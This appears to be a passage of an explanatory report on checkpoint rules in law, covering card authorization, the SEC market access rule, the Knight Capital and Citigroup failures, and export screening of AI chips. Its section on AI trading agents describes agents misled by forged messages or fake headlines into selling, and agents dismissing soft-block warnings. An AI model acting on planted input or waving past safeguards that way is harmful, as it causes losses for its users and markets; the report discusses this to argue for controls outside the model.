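# Rules that require a checkpoint before an action takes effect, and their use for AI agents

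## What is a checkpoint rule, and how does it differ from a ban?

When a customer pays by card in a shop, the terminal usually sends a request to the bank that issued the card, and the sale waits a second or two for the answer. The bank's computers check whether the card is valid, whether it has been reported stolen, whether the account can cover the amount and whether the purchase looks like fraud. The payment goes ahead if the bank approves it; otherwise, the customer has to find another way to pay.

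The bank's approval is a checkpoint, which is a control that an action must pass before it takes effect and that can stop the action. A checkpoint rule is a legal rule that requires a checkpoint for a class of actions. Many checkpoints exist without such a rule. Banks would check card payments even if no statute required it, because fraud costs them money. For many electronic payments, however, European law requires strong customer authentication, which means that the payer must prove their identity with at least two independent factors, such as a card and a code.

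Lawmakers have also used checkpoint rules in securities trading and export control. People are now asking whether to use them for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions in other systems, not only by producing text.

### The parts of a checkpoint rule

Anyone drafting such a rule has seven things to settle, and the card payment has an answer for each.

| Part | What it settles | In a card payment |
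|---|---|---|
| Action | Which acts must pass the check | Charging a purchase to a card account |
| Effect to prevent | The harm that the check is there to stop | Money leaving the account without the holder's consent, or beyond the holder's means |
| Release condition | The test that an action must meet to go through | Valid card, no report of theft, enough funds, no strong sign of fraud |
| Gatekeeper | The party responsible for running the checkpoint | The bank that issued the card |
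| Failure | What happens when nobody can complete the check | The shop refuses the sale, or takes small payments and sends the details later |
| Override | Who may let an action through after a refusal | Not the cashier; the cardholder can sometimes clear it with the bank |
| Record | What the gatekeeper must keep | A log of requests, answers and approval codes |

The row on failure simplifies a choice between failing closed and failing open. If the shop loses its connection to the bank, a checkpoint that fails closed stops every sale until the connection returns, which protects cardholders but angers waiting customers. One that fails open lets sales through unchecked. Shops that accept small payments offline use a mixture of the two and carry some risk of loss.

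The person or program acting cannot override a hard block but can dismiss a soft block, which is a warning. A rule can also let somebody else override the block. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, recommends locks that need two keys, so that separate people or organizations can hold them and no single deception or breach of trust opens the lock. Its examples are the safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the right command. The tutorial also uses the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person occasion to judge whether the access is necessary. A soft block works in roughly the same way, making a person stop and think without preventing them from going ahead.

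### Why requiring the control outlaws everything without it

Under a checkpoint rule, no action in a class A may take effect unless it has passed a check C. A system breaks the rule if it contains any route by which an action in A can take effect without passing C, whatever the builder calls that route and whether or not it has led to harm. For example, if the law required the issuer's approval for every card payment, a terminal that could take money without that approval would be unlawful even if every customer were honest.

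So a legislature can get rid of a practice without naming it. This is how the United States outlawed unfiltered access, in which traders sent orders to an exchange under a broker's identifier without the broker checking them first.

A ban, by contrast, lists what people may not do, and anything not on the list stays lawful. Computer designers face the same choice, and Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a system should start from no access and then identify the conditions that permit it. (They credit the principle to E. Glaser, who later chaired the panel behind the other founding text discussed below.) They reason that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains. An error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and in normal use nobody may notice. The argument applies fairly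 well to law. A trader whose legitimate order is rejected will call the broker within minutes, but a regulator may not hear for years about a dangerous practice that the drafters of a ban failed to foresee.

It carries over only to actions that fit the definition of A, though. A rule about card payments does not cover bank transfers, so a thief who persuades the victim to make one has found a bypass, a route to the same effect that avoids the checkpoint. The release condition matters just as much, because if no action can meet it, the rule is effectively a ban, and if every action meets it, the rule only adds paperwork.

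### One stolen card under four kinds of rule

Suppose a thief has copied the details of someone's card and wants to buy a television with them.

The law can ban the purchase, and criminal law already forbids spending from other people's accounts. But that prohibition works through fear of punishment, so a thief who does not expect to get caught will still buy the television. A legislature could go further and ban a risky practice outright, such as card sales by telephone, where the seller never sees the card. That would stop this thief if the order came by phone, but it would also stop every honest telephone order.

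Under a duty to report, the bank must tell the authorities about payments that look suspicious. The report may help the police find the thief, but the payment has already gone through. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a similar proposal for corporate wrongdoing, which Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels modelled on the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to report their suspicions but would not have to do anything more to disrupt the wrongdoing. Finding out afterwards is sometimes enough. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an army that learns its tactical plan has leaked and can draw up another, which makes the stolen copy worthless. They add that computer systems rarely rely on this approach, because a clever intruder can erase the record of the intrusion.

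Liability determines who bears a loss after it occurs. If the bank must refund the cardholder, it has a reason to check payments, and it may well build the same checkpoint that a checkpoint rule would have required. It may also find that refunds cost less than checks. Liability leaves that decision to the bank.

Under a checkpoint rule, the payment waits until the bank has checked it. If the bank spots the fraud, the thief leaves without the television and there is no loss to report or refund. If the purchase looks ordinary, the thief gets the television. The bank may also refuse an honest customer who is shopping in an unfamiliar city. Since no release condition catches everything, it makes sense for a legal system to keep the other three tools as well. Theft remains a crime, and somebody still has to bear the losses from any fraud the bank misses.

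### The idea in computer security

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its existing defences kept outsiders out but did not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account from writing a program to seize control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the Air Force assigned to the problem. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do, and blocks whatever the list does not authorize.

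Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that performs the check. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements. Anderson points out that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. By the same reasoning, a firm that the law exempts from a checkpoint must be trustworthy enough to operate without one.

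The study describes a Honeywell computer of the period that failed this standard. It had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a sort. But a program had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the standard either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. It was also open to tampering, as attackers had shown in several penetration exercises. Anderson doubted, however, that such exercises could prove a system safe, because when testers fail to break in, the system's security is still unknown.

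Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the second requirement into the principle of complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority. This includes access while the system is starting up, recovering from a crash, shutting down or undergoing maintenance. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request, and designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers an earlier approval instead of checking again. Card payments have a similar problem when a subscription keeps charging a customer who agreed to it once, years ago.

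"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes protection as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. A law that requires a checkpoint similarly achieves little if there are ways around it. Still, the paper offers its design principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and treats a violation as a reason to review the design carefully. That approach seems right for law too, where the "system" may be thousands of firms that nobody can inspect in full.

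### The idea in regulation

Scholars of regulation have mostly sorted rules by what they make firms do. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three stages at which a rule can intervene. Technology-based rules, often called prescriptive, apply while the firm is acting and specify equipment to use or steps to follow. Performance-based rules apply to the output. For example, a rule may limit workers' exposure to a chemical but let the firm choose how to meet the limit. Management-based rules apply to planning and require the firm to study its own hazards and write its own procedures. Some require only a plan, such as a Massachusetts law that makes firms plan to use less of certain toxic chemicals but does not require them to carry out the plans.

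In this scheme a checkpoint rule is fundamentally prescriptive, because it makes one step compulsory at the moment of action. But it may prescribe little else. The law can fix where the check happens and let the gatekeeper set the release condition, so that a bank must approve each payment but decides for itself which payments look fraudulent. Such a rule starts to resemble management-based regulation, such as the US food safety rules for meat and poultry. Processors must identify the "critical control points" in their production, where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. They must set a limit for each point, and if a breach of the limit has contaminated a product, they must keep it off the market. The firm picks both the points and the limits, whereas under a checkpoint rule the law picks the point. The release condition can also depend on results, as when a bank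 refuses any payment that would take an account past its limit, which makes the rule somewhat like a performance standard. Each version has the advantages and drawbacks of the type of regulation it resembles.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term gatekeeper liability for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Accountants are a standard case. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, notes that a publicly traded company in the United States must obtain a certified accountant's sign-off before it releases its annual report. That requirement is a checkpoint rule. A legislature may add gatekeeper liability to it, so that the accountant must pay if a fraud gets past, but either can exist without the other. A gatekeeper who is only subject to liability must prevent wrongdoing but can choose how, while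 one who skips a required check has broken a checkpoint rule even if there was no wrongdoing to find.

A checkpoint is weaker when the party being checked can choose its gatekeeper. *The New Gatekeepers* describes a federal order that made Facebook hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could respond by hiring a different one. The article attributes more power to firms that police their own suppliers and contractors, since losing such a customer can be devastating for a supplier or contractor. A card thief can't look for a more lenient bank, because the card is tied to the bank that issued it.

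### AI agents and tool calls

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes AI agent systems as capable of planning and of taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. It lists writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, and shopping among the things agents already do. The language model at the centre of an agent acts by producing a tool call, which is a structured request for software outside the model to carry out an action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. The developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation and return the result to the model. In the weather example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model's output names a tool, "get_weather", and supplies an input, San Francisco. The application reads both and runs the matching program.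 A request to send money could take the same form, with an amount and a payee in place of a city, and the application would receive it before any money moved.

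## How did a rule on pre-trade checks end unfiltered market access, and what followed?

U.S. stock exchanges take orders only from their members, which must be registered broker-dealers (firms that trade for customers, for themselves or for both). Anyone else has to go through a broker. The order reaches the exchange under that broker's market participant identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for it, no matter who decided to place it.

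By 2010, a growing number of professional traders were placing orders under a broker's identifier with little or no involvement from the broker. When the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, adopted its market access rule, it distinguished several such arrangements. Under direct market access, the customer's order passes through the broker's trading systems before reaching the exchange. Under sponsored access, the order bypasses those systems, though it may still pass through a filter on the way to the exchange. Unfiltered access, also called naked access, is sponsored access without a filter.

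The main attraction was speed. WatersTechnology's *Aite* reported an estimate that a typical direct-access connection took between 4 and 8 milliseconds. Markets by then handled orders in milliseconds or even microseconds, so a delay that long could let someone else take a good price first. Customers could also save on commissions and exchange fees, and keep their trading strategies more private.

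The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second for two minutes before anyone notices. If the average order is for 300 shares at $20, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total. A broker providing unfiltered access was responsible for every trade, but it might not know about these orders and would have no way to stop them. The SEC understood that some brokers simply relied on their customers' assurances that controls were in place.

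### What the rule requires

The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January 2010 and received 47 comment letters. All five commissioners voted for it on 3 November that year, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access* reported. The rule begins by requiring any broker with access to an exchange to keep a documented system of controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. A broker serving small investors can set up its checks differently from one serving high-speed traders, but the clauses that follow set minimum requirements.

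Under one of these checks, the broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. Orders count towards the limit as soon as they are entered, even if they have not yet traded. One commenter wanted brokers to block further orders only after completed trades had breached the limit, but the SEC refused because a fast program can build up a huge exposure in the meantime. For strategies that place many orders and expect few of them to trade, the SEC does let a broker discount the unexecuted orders if it has a reasonable model of how likely they are to go through and keeps checking that the model is accurate.

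A broker can also divide a customer's limit among exchanges. With a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges, it could allow $200,000 at each. But it could not shift the unused part of one allowance to another exchange, because it has to set each separate check as if the customer had used its full allowance at the others.

Another clause requires the broker's systems to catch mistakes by rejecting orders whose price or size is out of bounds, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC gave the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 and instead enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000.00. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit check can't distinguish them, but comparing the price with the current market quote can reveal the error.

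The broker's systems must also block orders for securities that the customer may not trade, and orders that fail legal requirements that can be met only before an order is entered. Those requirements include respecting a trading halt and, before a short sale, having reason to believe that the shares can be borrowed. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the trading systems. The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately but may check them for fraud and manipulation later. This part of the rule required brokers to have working systems for meeting their existing obligations, and the SEC stressed that it created no new substantive ones.

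All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy its filter from a software company or use one that an exchange provides, but only the broker may decide to change the settings. The supplier must also be independent of the customer whose orders go through the filter. Several commenters objected that some customers had excellent risk technology of their own. The SEC replied that such customers could add stricter limits, but that a broker relying on a customer's technology would be letting the customer police itself.

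Finally, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Some commenters suggested letting a compliance officer or an outside firm sign instead, but the SEC wanted the most senior person in the firm to take responsibility.

These clauses end unfiltered access without needing to mention it. A broker must reject any order over the limit, and it can't reject an order that has already reached the exchange, so the check must come first. The SEC itself concluded that this "will necessarily eliminate" unfiltered access. Sponsored access survived, because a customer's order may still skip the broker's main trading systems if it passes through a filter that the broker controls. A ban on sponsored access would have outlawed this filtered access too.

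### Choosing the gatekeeper and closing a bypass

The SEC required brokers to run the checks, although several commenters wanted exchanges to do it. The commenters argued that every order has to reach an exchange anyway, so a check there would treat all orders alike, and that some exchanges already offered filters. Their argument had merit, since a check at the destination is harder to avoid than one along the way. But brokers bear the immediate financial risk of the orders and are responsible for whatever happens under their identifiers. As the example of the divided credit limit shows, a broker can also add up a customer's orders across all exchanges, while an exchange sees only the orders sent to it. Exchanges remained free to add checks of their own.

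The draft rule could have let some orders reach the market without passing any check it required. It placed the duty to check on brokers that were members of an exchange or subscribers to an alternative trading system. These systems, which operate in the United States alongside exchanges, also match buyers with sellers but may admit subscribers who are not brokers. The draft did not cover a hedge fund that subscribed directly to such a system, because the fund was not a broker. It did not cover the broker operating the system either, because that broker was not a subscriber.

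The SEC had asked about this gap, and none of the nine commenters who addressed it defended leaving it open. They disagreed about who should close it. One suggested the broker that clears the fund's trades, another wanted to require every subscriber to become a broker, and a third would have applied the rule to the fund itself. The other six preferred the broker that operates the trading system. The SEC agreed with them and rewrote its definition of market access to include access that an operator gives to anyone who is not a broker. This change brought about 80 trading systems under the rule and raised the estimated number of firms covered to 1,375.

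Commenters also told the SEC that the draft covered too much. An exchange may have to pass an order to another exchange that is showing a better price, and it uses a routing broker to do so. Commenters saw no point in checking such an order again when a broker had just checked it, and said the routing broker might not know enough about the original customer to apply a credit limit. The SEC exempted routing brokers from most of the rule when they do only this job, but still required them to block orders with an abnormal price or size and orders that look like duplicates.

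This seems a sensible way to relax computer security's principle of complete mediation. The first broker's credit check remains valid when the order moves to another exchange, but its check for errors does not, because the routing software can introduce new ones. Two years later, a router at a large broker introduced such an error.

### What happened to trading costs

Brokers had to comply with most of the rule by July 2011, but the checks on credit and capital did not take effect until 30 November. In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) used the November date to study whether the new checks slowed orders down and how the cost of trading changed.

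Their argument starts with market makers, who post prices at which they will buy and sell. When news changes what a share is worth, a fast trader may buy at the old price before the market maker can withdraw it. Losses to better-informed or faster traders are called adverse selection, and market makers recover them by offering everyone slightly worse prices. If the checks slowed the fastest traders, market makers would have more time to update their prices and could afford to offer better ones.

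The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* gives the design in detail. The sample has 120 stocks, 40 each of large, medium and small companies, observed from October 2011 to January 2012. That makes 9,600 stock-days, with about two months on each side of the change. The basic model is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γt + β·POSTₜ + controls + εᵢₜ

where y is the outcome for stock i on day t, αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between stocks, γt is a time trend, and POST equals 1 once the checks are in force. The controls in the main regressions are the share price, how much the price moved during the day and how heavily the stock traded. The coefficient β estimates the change that came with the checks.

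Orders slowed down. Of the trades that hit a newly posted best price, the share in the 200-microsecond band fell by 2.1 percentage points, and the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. Market makers more often managed to revise or cancel a quote within a few milliseconds of a trade elsewhere. The numbers of quotes and trades both fell by between 15% and 25%, which fits the paper's conclusion that the delay drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market.

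The table shows the effects on trading costs, as percentages of the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Price impact, the paper's measure of adverse selection, is how far the midpoint moves in the direction of a trade in the seconds after it. The effective spread is how far the trade price was from the midpoint. The realized spread is what the market maker keeps after the price has moved.

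| Measure | Sample average | Change with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact after 1 second | 0.028 | −0.004 |
| Price impact after 5 seconds | 0.037 | −0.005 |
| Price impact after 15 seconds | 0.044 | −0.007 |
| Effective spread | 0.067 | −0.004 |
| Realized spread after 5 seconds | 0.031 | No significant change |

Adverse selection fell by roughly 15% of its average, and the cost of trading fell by about 6%. The saving is around 40 cents on $10,000 of stock, which is small for one investor but adds up across a market. Since the realized spread did not change, market makers seem to have passed the whole benefit on to the traders they dealt with.

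A simple before-and-after comparison can mistake the effect of some other event for that of a rule, so the researchers ran further tests. They repeated the analysis around 30 November 2012, when nothing had changed, and found no significant effect. They also found no fall in price impact around July 2011, when the rest of the rule took effect, which suggests that the credit and capital checks were the cause. Finally, they compared the medium and small US stocks with Canadian companies of similar size that traded only in Canada. Daily trades per stock fell by 1,059 in the US group, against an average of 5,781, and barely changed in the Canadian group. The Canadian data are coarser and contain no good matches for the largest US companies, so this comparison supports the result but is not conclusive.

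On the day the credit and capital checks took effect, Adam Afshar, the head of an automated trading firm, told a New York conference that the rule could create a two-tier market in which brokers traded faster than their customers (Flanagan, 2011, *Market Access Rule Debated*). Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the checks did add delay, but their results suggest that the delay helped ordinary traders on average. They did not compare brokers with their customers, so their study doesn't show whether customers became slower than brokers, as Afshar warned they might.

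The SEC had tried to limit the problem by applying the rule to brokers' own trading as well. But a firm that becomes a broker can run the checks inside its own systems, and one commenter expected some algorithmic traders to register for that reason. Others worried about small firms that used sponsored access to pool their volume and earn the discounts that exchanges give to large traders. Commenters also disputed the SEC's estimates of compliance costs, which averaged tens of thousands of dollars per broker and assumed that most already had suitable controls. Two commenters thought that buying the systems would cost over $1 million or $2 million a year.

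None of this evidence shows how many accidents the rule prevented, though preventing them was its main purpose. The study measures everyday trading costs over four months, and a program may not run out of control in that time even without the rule. If a filter stops a runaway program at its first order, market prices also show no trace of it. The failures are much better documented because regulators investigate them.

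### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, an old router function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

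In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. When the exchange opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. With no working counter to stop it, the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

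Those 212 parent orders led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Getting rid of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year, and Knight did have checks, but they came before the router. They had nothing to catch, because the 212 parent orders were genuine and the error arose afterwards. One control did limit the prices of child orders, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, as these 212 were. The SEC found that Knight needed a check immediately before orders left for the market, such as a comparison of the router's output with its input. Knight therefore lacked complete mediation, because it checked the parent orders but not the program that turned them into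 the orders sent to the market.

The capital limit failed for a different reason. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a parent order went into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, displayed positions only after the trades had happened, and it lagged on busy days. It did not show the limits or send alerts, so an employee had to watch the screen and remember the limits. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but the router kept sending orders.

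Knight's staff had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and employees generally did not read them.

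On paper, Knight had done much of what the rule required. Its compliance staff had reviewed its controls and judged them sufficient, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed the annual certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. A correctly worded certificate would have rested on the same review, so it probably would not have saved Knight.

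In October 2013, the SEC announced the first enforcement action under the rule, in which Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). The rule applied to Knight because it covered all market access. Knight was a broker sending orders through its own router, so a ban only on customers' unfiltered access would not have applied.

### Citigroup in London, 2022

Britain has different rules with a similar aim. A large investment firm that trades by algorithm must have effective controls that keep its trading within suitable limits and prevent it from sending erroneous orders. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how Citigroup's London business fell short. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.)

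On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the total before going ahead, but looked at a field that relied on an outside price source, which was unavailable that morning. The software substituted −1 for the missing price, multiplied it by the quantity and displayed −58 million. Apart from the sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

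A window then popped up with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. It mixed 65 hard blocks with 646 soft blocks and let the trader dismiss all the soft ones without reading them, which the trader did. One of the soft blocks, near the bottom of the list, should have warned that the basket exceeded $100 million. Instead, it displayed a message that the software could not calculate the basket's value because it lacked market data. This check therefore failed open, disabled by the same missing prices that had misled the trader.

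The hard blocks stopped the orders they applied to. According to Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, Citigroup's controls held back $255 billion of the basket and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The PRA puts the second figure at $196 billion. But the hard limit of $2 billion applied to each stock separately, so a basket of several hundred stocks could be enormous without breaching it. In London, Citigroup had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Its New York desk had had one for about nine years, and the PRA concluded that such a block would have stopped the entire order.

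Controls inside the algorithm did better, suspending 242 orders worth $163 billion. One of them paused trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reconsidered it since. The algorithm was also designed to sell gradually over the day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European indices had briefly dropped.

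The teams responsible for monitoring orders were slower. One team was on leave, and the employee covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled, that team sent an email about the other eight, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total.

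Earlier incidents at the same firm show less visible ways a checkpoint can fail. In January 2021 Citigroup's staff switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when an exchange reported that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The router generated more than a million orders before staff stopped it. Monitoring missed the problem because it relied on alerts from the check that had been switched off. The PRA also found that in just over a year traders had changed the maximum order value in a system for quoting prices to clients about 985 times without the approval that Citigroup's policy required, because they did not know they needed it. Of those changes, 31 raised the limit.

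### What examiners still find

Fines under the US rule came to about $80 million in its first ten years. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, call this regulation by enforcement, in which firms have to work out what "reasonably designed" means from informal guidance and other firms' penalties. The complaint has some merit, because the flexibility that lets a small broker and a high-speed one run different checks also leaves both unsure whether their limits are low enough.

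Brokers still often have trouble setting limits. A limit that no realistic order can reach may formally satisfy the rule, but it doesn't stop any orders. *Market Access Rule*, which sets out the 2026 findings of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists brokers whose thresholds made no sense for their business or who could not show how they had chosen them. Some raised a customer's limit during the day without approval or without making sure it went back down afterwards.

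Other findings concern orders that avoid a check. Some firms excluded whole types of order from their price controls, including orders meant to execute at the market's close. Others ran several control systems and did not consider a customer's activity across all of them. Some let an exchange or trading system set the financial limits for their orders, or used a supplier's tool without understanding how it worked, so they lacked the direct and exclusive control that the rule requires. FINRA does not say how many firms had each problem, so the list can't show whether compliance is improving.

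It also describes good practice, some of which would have helped in London. If one price source is unavailable, the control should use another, such as the previous day's closing price. Employees who release an order after a soft block should record their reasons, and a supervisor should review those reasons separately. Firms should also test whether their hard blocks trigger.

### When an AI agent places the order

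The checks are the same whoever or whatever composed the order, because the rule applies to market access. The SEC wrote it with automated trading in mind. If an AI agent places an order through a US broker, the broker must run the same checks and bears the same responsibility as if the customer had typed it. Some customers already use agents to trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure from the retail broker Robinhood of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

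The requirement that the broker control the checks seems especially useful for AI agents. A customer can tell an agent never to spend more than $5,000, but the agent may misread the instruction, or a forged message may cause it to do something else. That instruction belongs to the customer, so the broker can't count it as one of its controls. The broker's own limit is in separate software that the forged message does not reach. A hard block on order size would also catch an agent that confused quantity with value, as the trader in London did. Soft blocks are less reassuring, since a program could dismiss 646 warnings even faster than a person can.

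Developers of trading agents have not always built in limits. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs, seven of which had published code. None of the seven had code outside the language model to enforce a limit on losses or position size. They also lacked code for executing orders, so anyone who connected one to a real account would depend on the broker's checks and whatever limits they added themselves.

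Those checks work best against an order that is wrong in itself, and less well when many reasonable-looking orders arrive together. Wang and Saxena showed a fake headline to three language models, and all three sold their entire position. When the researchers simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run. In another simulation without fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell turned a 9.2% drop into a 17.3% drop. The pause that US exchanges impose when a large stock moves too far did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts that did not wait for a model to respond, combined with hard limits on losses outside the model, prevented both effects.

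A real market would have a greater variety of traders, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how likely such a crash is. But it does point to a gap in the release condition. If a customer places a single order, near the market price, to sell shares they own, the broker has little reason to reject it under Rule 15c3-5, even if hundreds of other customers' agents are doing the same. FINRA recommends that brokers monitor how all the child orders split from one large order together affect the price. A broker with thousands of AI agents among its customers could apply a similar check to all their orders together, although the rule does not clearly require it.

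## How does export screening stop a shipment before it leaves?

Export controls have time to stop a shipment because goods must reach a port, an airport or a land border before they can leave the country. A broker's filter, by comparison, has a fraction of a second to catch a bad order. The United States uses the extra time to run several checks on sensitive shipments, and divides the work among the exporter, the government and the carrier.

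Advanced AI chips are among the most closely screened exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It has repeatedly tightened its rules on these chips since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest changes, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get to develop and run the most advanced AI models.

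### From order to departure

Suppose a data centre company in Shanghai orders 500 Nvidia H200 chips from an American supplier. The supplier first has to classify them. The bureau's control list describes goods by their technical characteristics and gives each description a number. The H200 falls under 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips. Much depends on a score called total processing performance, roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

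Exporters classify their own products, so a careless or dishonest one can put a chip in the wrong category. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) therefore starts from the strictest classification for factories that make or package advanced chips for other companies. Under a rule it amended in April, it presumes that certain advanced chips belong in the top category of 3A090 unless the firms involved meet its conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar default for computers.

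The classification and the destination determine whether the sale needs a licence, and an H200 bound for China needs one. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse such applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than a set memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, since they could use the chips over the internet, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

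An independent American laboratory also has to test the chips before they leave, to confirm that they perform as the application says. The lab can't have a financial interest in any party to the sale. It may test only a sample, but it chooses the sample itself. This test is valuable because most of the other steps rely on paperwork.

The supplier also checks the buyer, the delivery address and anyone else involved in the sale against the government's published lists of companies and people to whom it restricts exports. The best known is the Entity List. Exporters typically use software for this check. They also ask what the goods are for, because some military uses require a licence even if the buyer isn't on a list.

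The exporter or its agent then submits an export filing, entering the parties, the goods, their value, the classification and the licence number into a government database called the Automated Export System. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing to the Automated Export System (AES)* requires this for every physical export that needs a licence application, however small. The filing also states to the government that the export is authorized, so a false one may itself be an offence.

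If the system accepts the filing, it returns a confirmation number, the Internal Transaction Number. eCFR's *General Requirements*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, requires the carrier to have proof of filing 24 hours before it loads the goods onto a ship, or two hours before a plane is due to leave. Missing or invalid data produce a "fatal error", which blocks the shipment until the exporter corrects the data and files again. An entry that merely looks unlikely produces a "verify" message, which gives the exporter four days to make any correction and doesn't hold up the shipment.

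The carrier makes the last check. It must not load or move the cargo unless the documents show proof of filing or state why none is needed. An airline can do this without knowing anything about chips or China, because it only has to look for the right entry on the first page of the air waybill, the document that travels with air freight. This release condition is simple enough for almost any carrier to apply reliably, but a confirmation number shows only that somebody has filed, not that the description in the filing is true.

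When the filing system is down, most goods may leave with a note on their documents, and the exporter files once the system is working again. Goods that need a licence have to wait. This seems a good compromise, since holding every shipment would strand a lot of cargo. Some trusted exporters may also file up to five days after departure, but eCFR's *Automated Export System (AES)* lists the need for a licence and the presence of a listed party among the grounds for refusing them this privilege.

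The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that a filing takes an average of 3 minutes and a licence application about 30 minutes. These figures leave out the wait for a decision and the work of finding out who the customer is.

### Checks the law requires, and checks that firms choose

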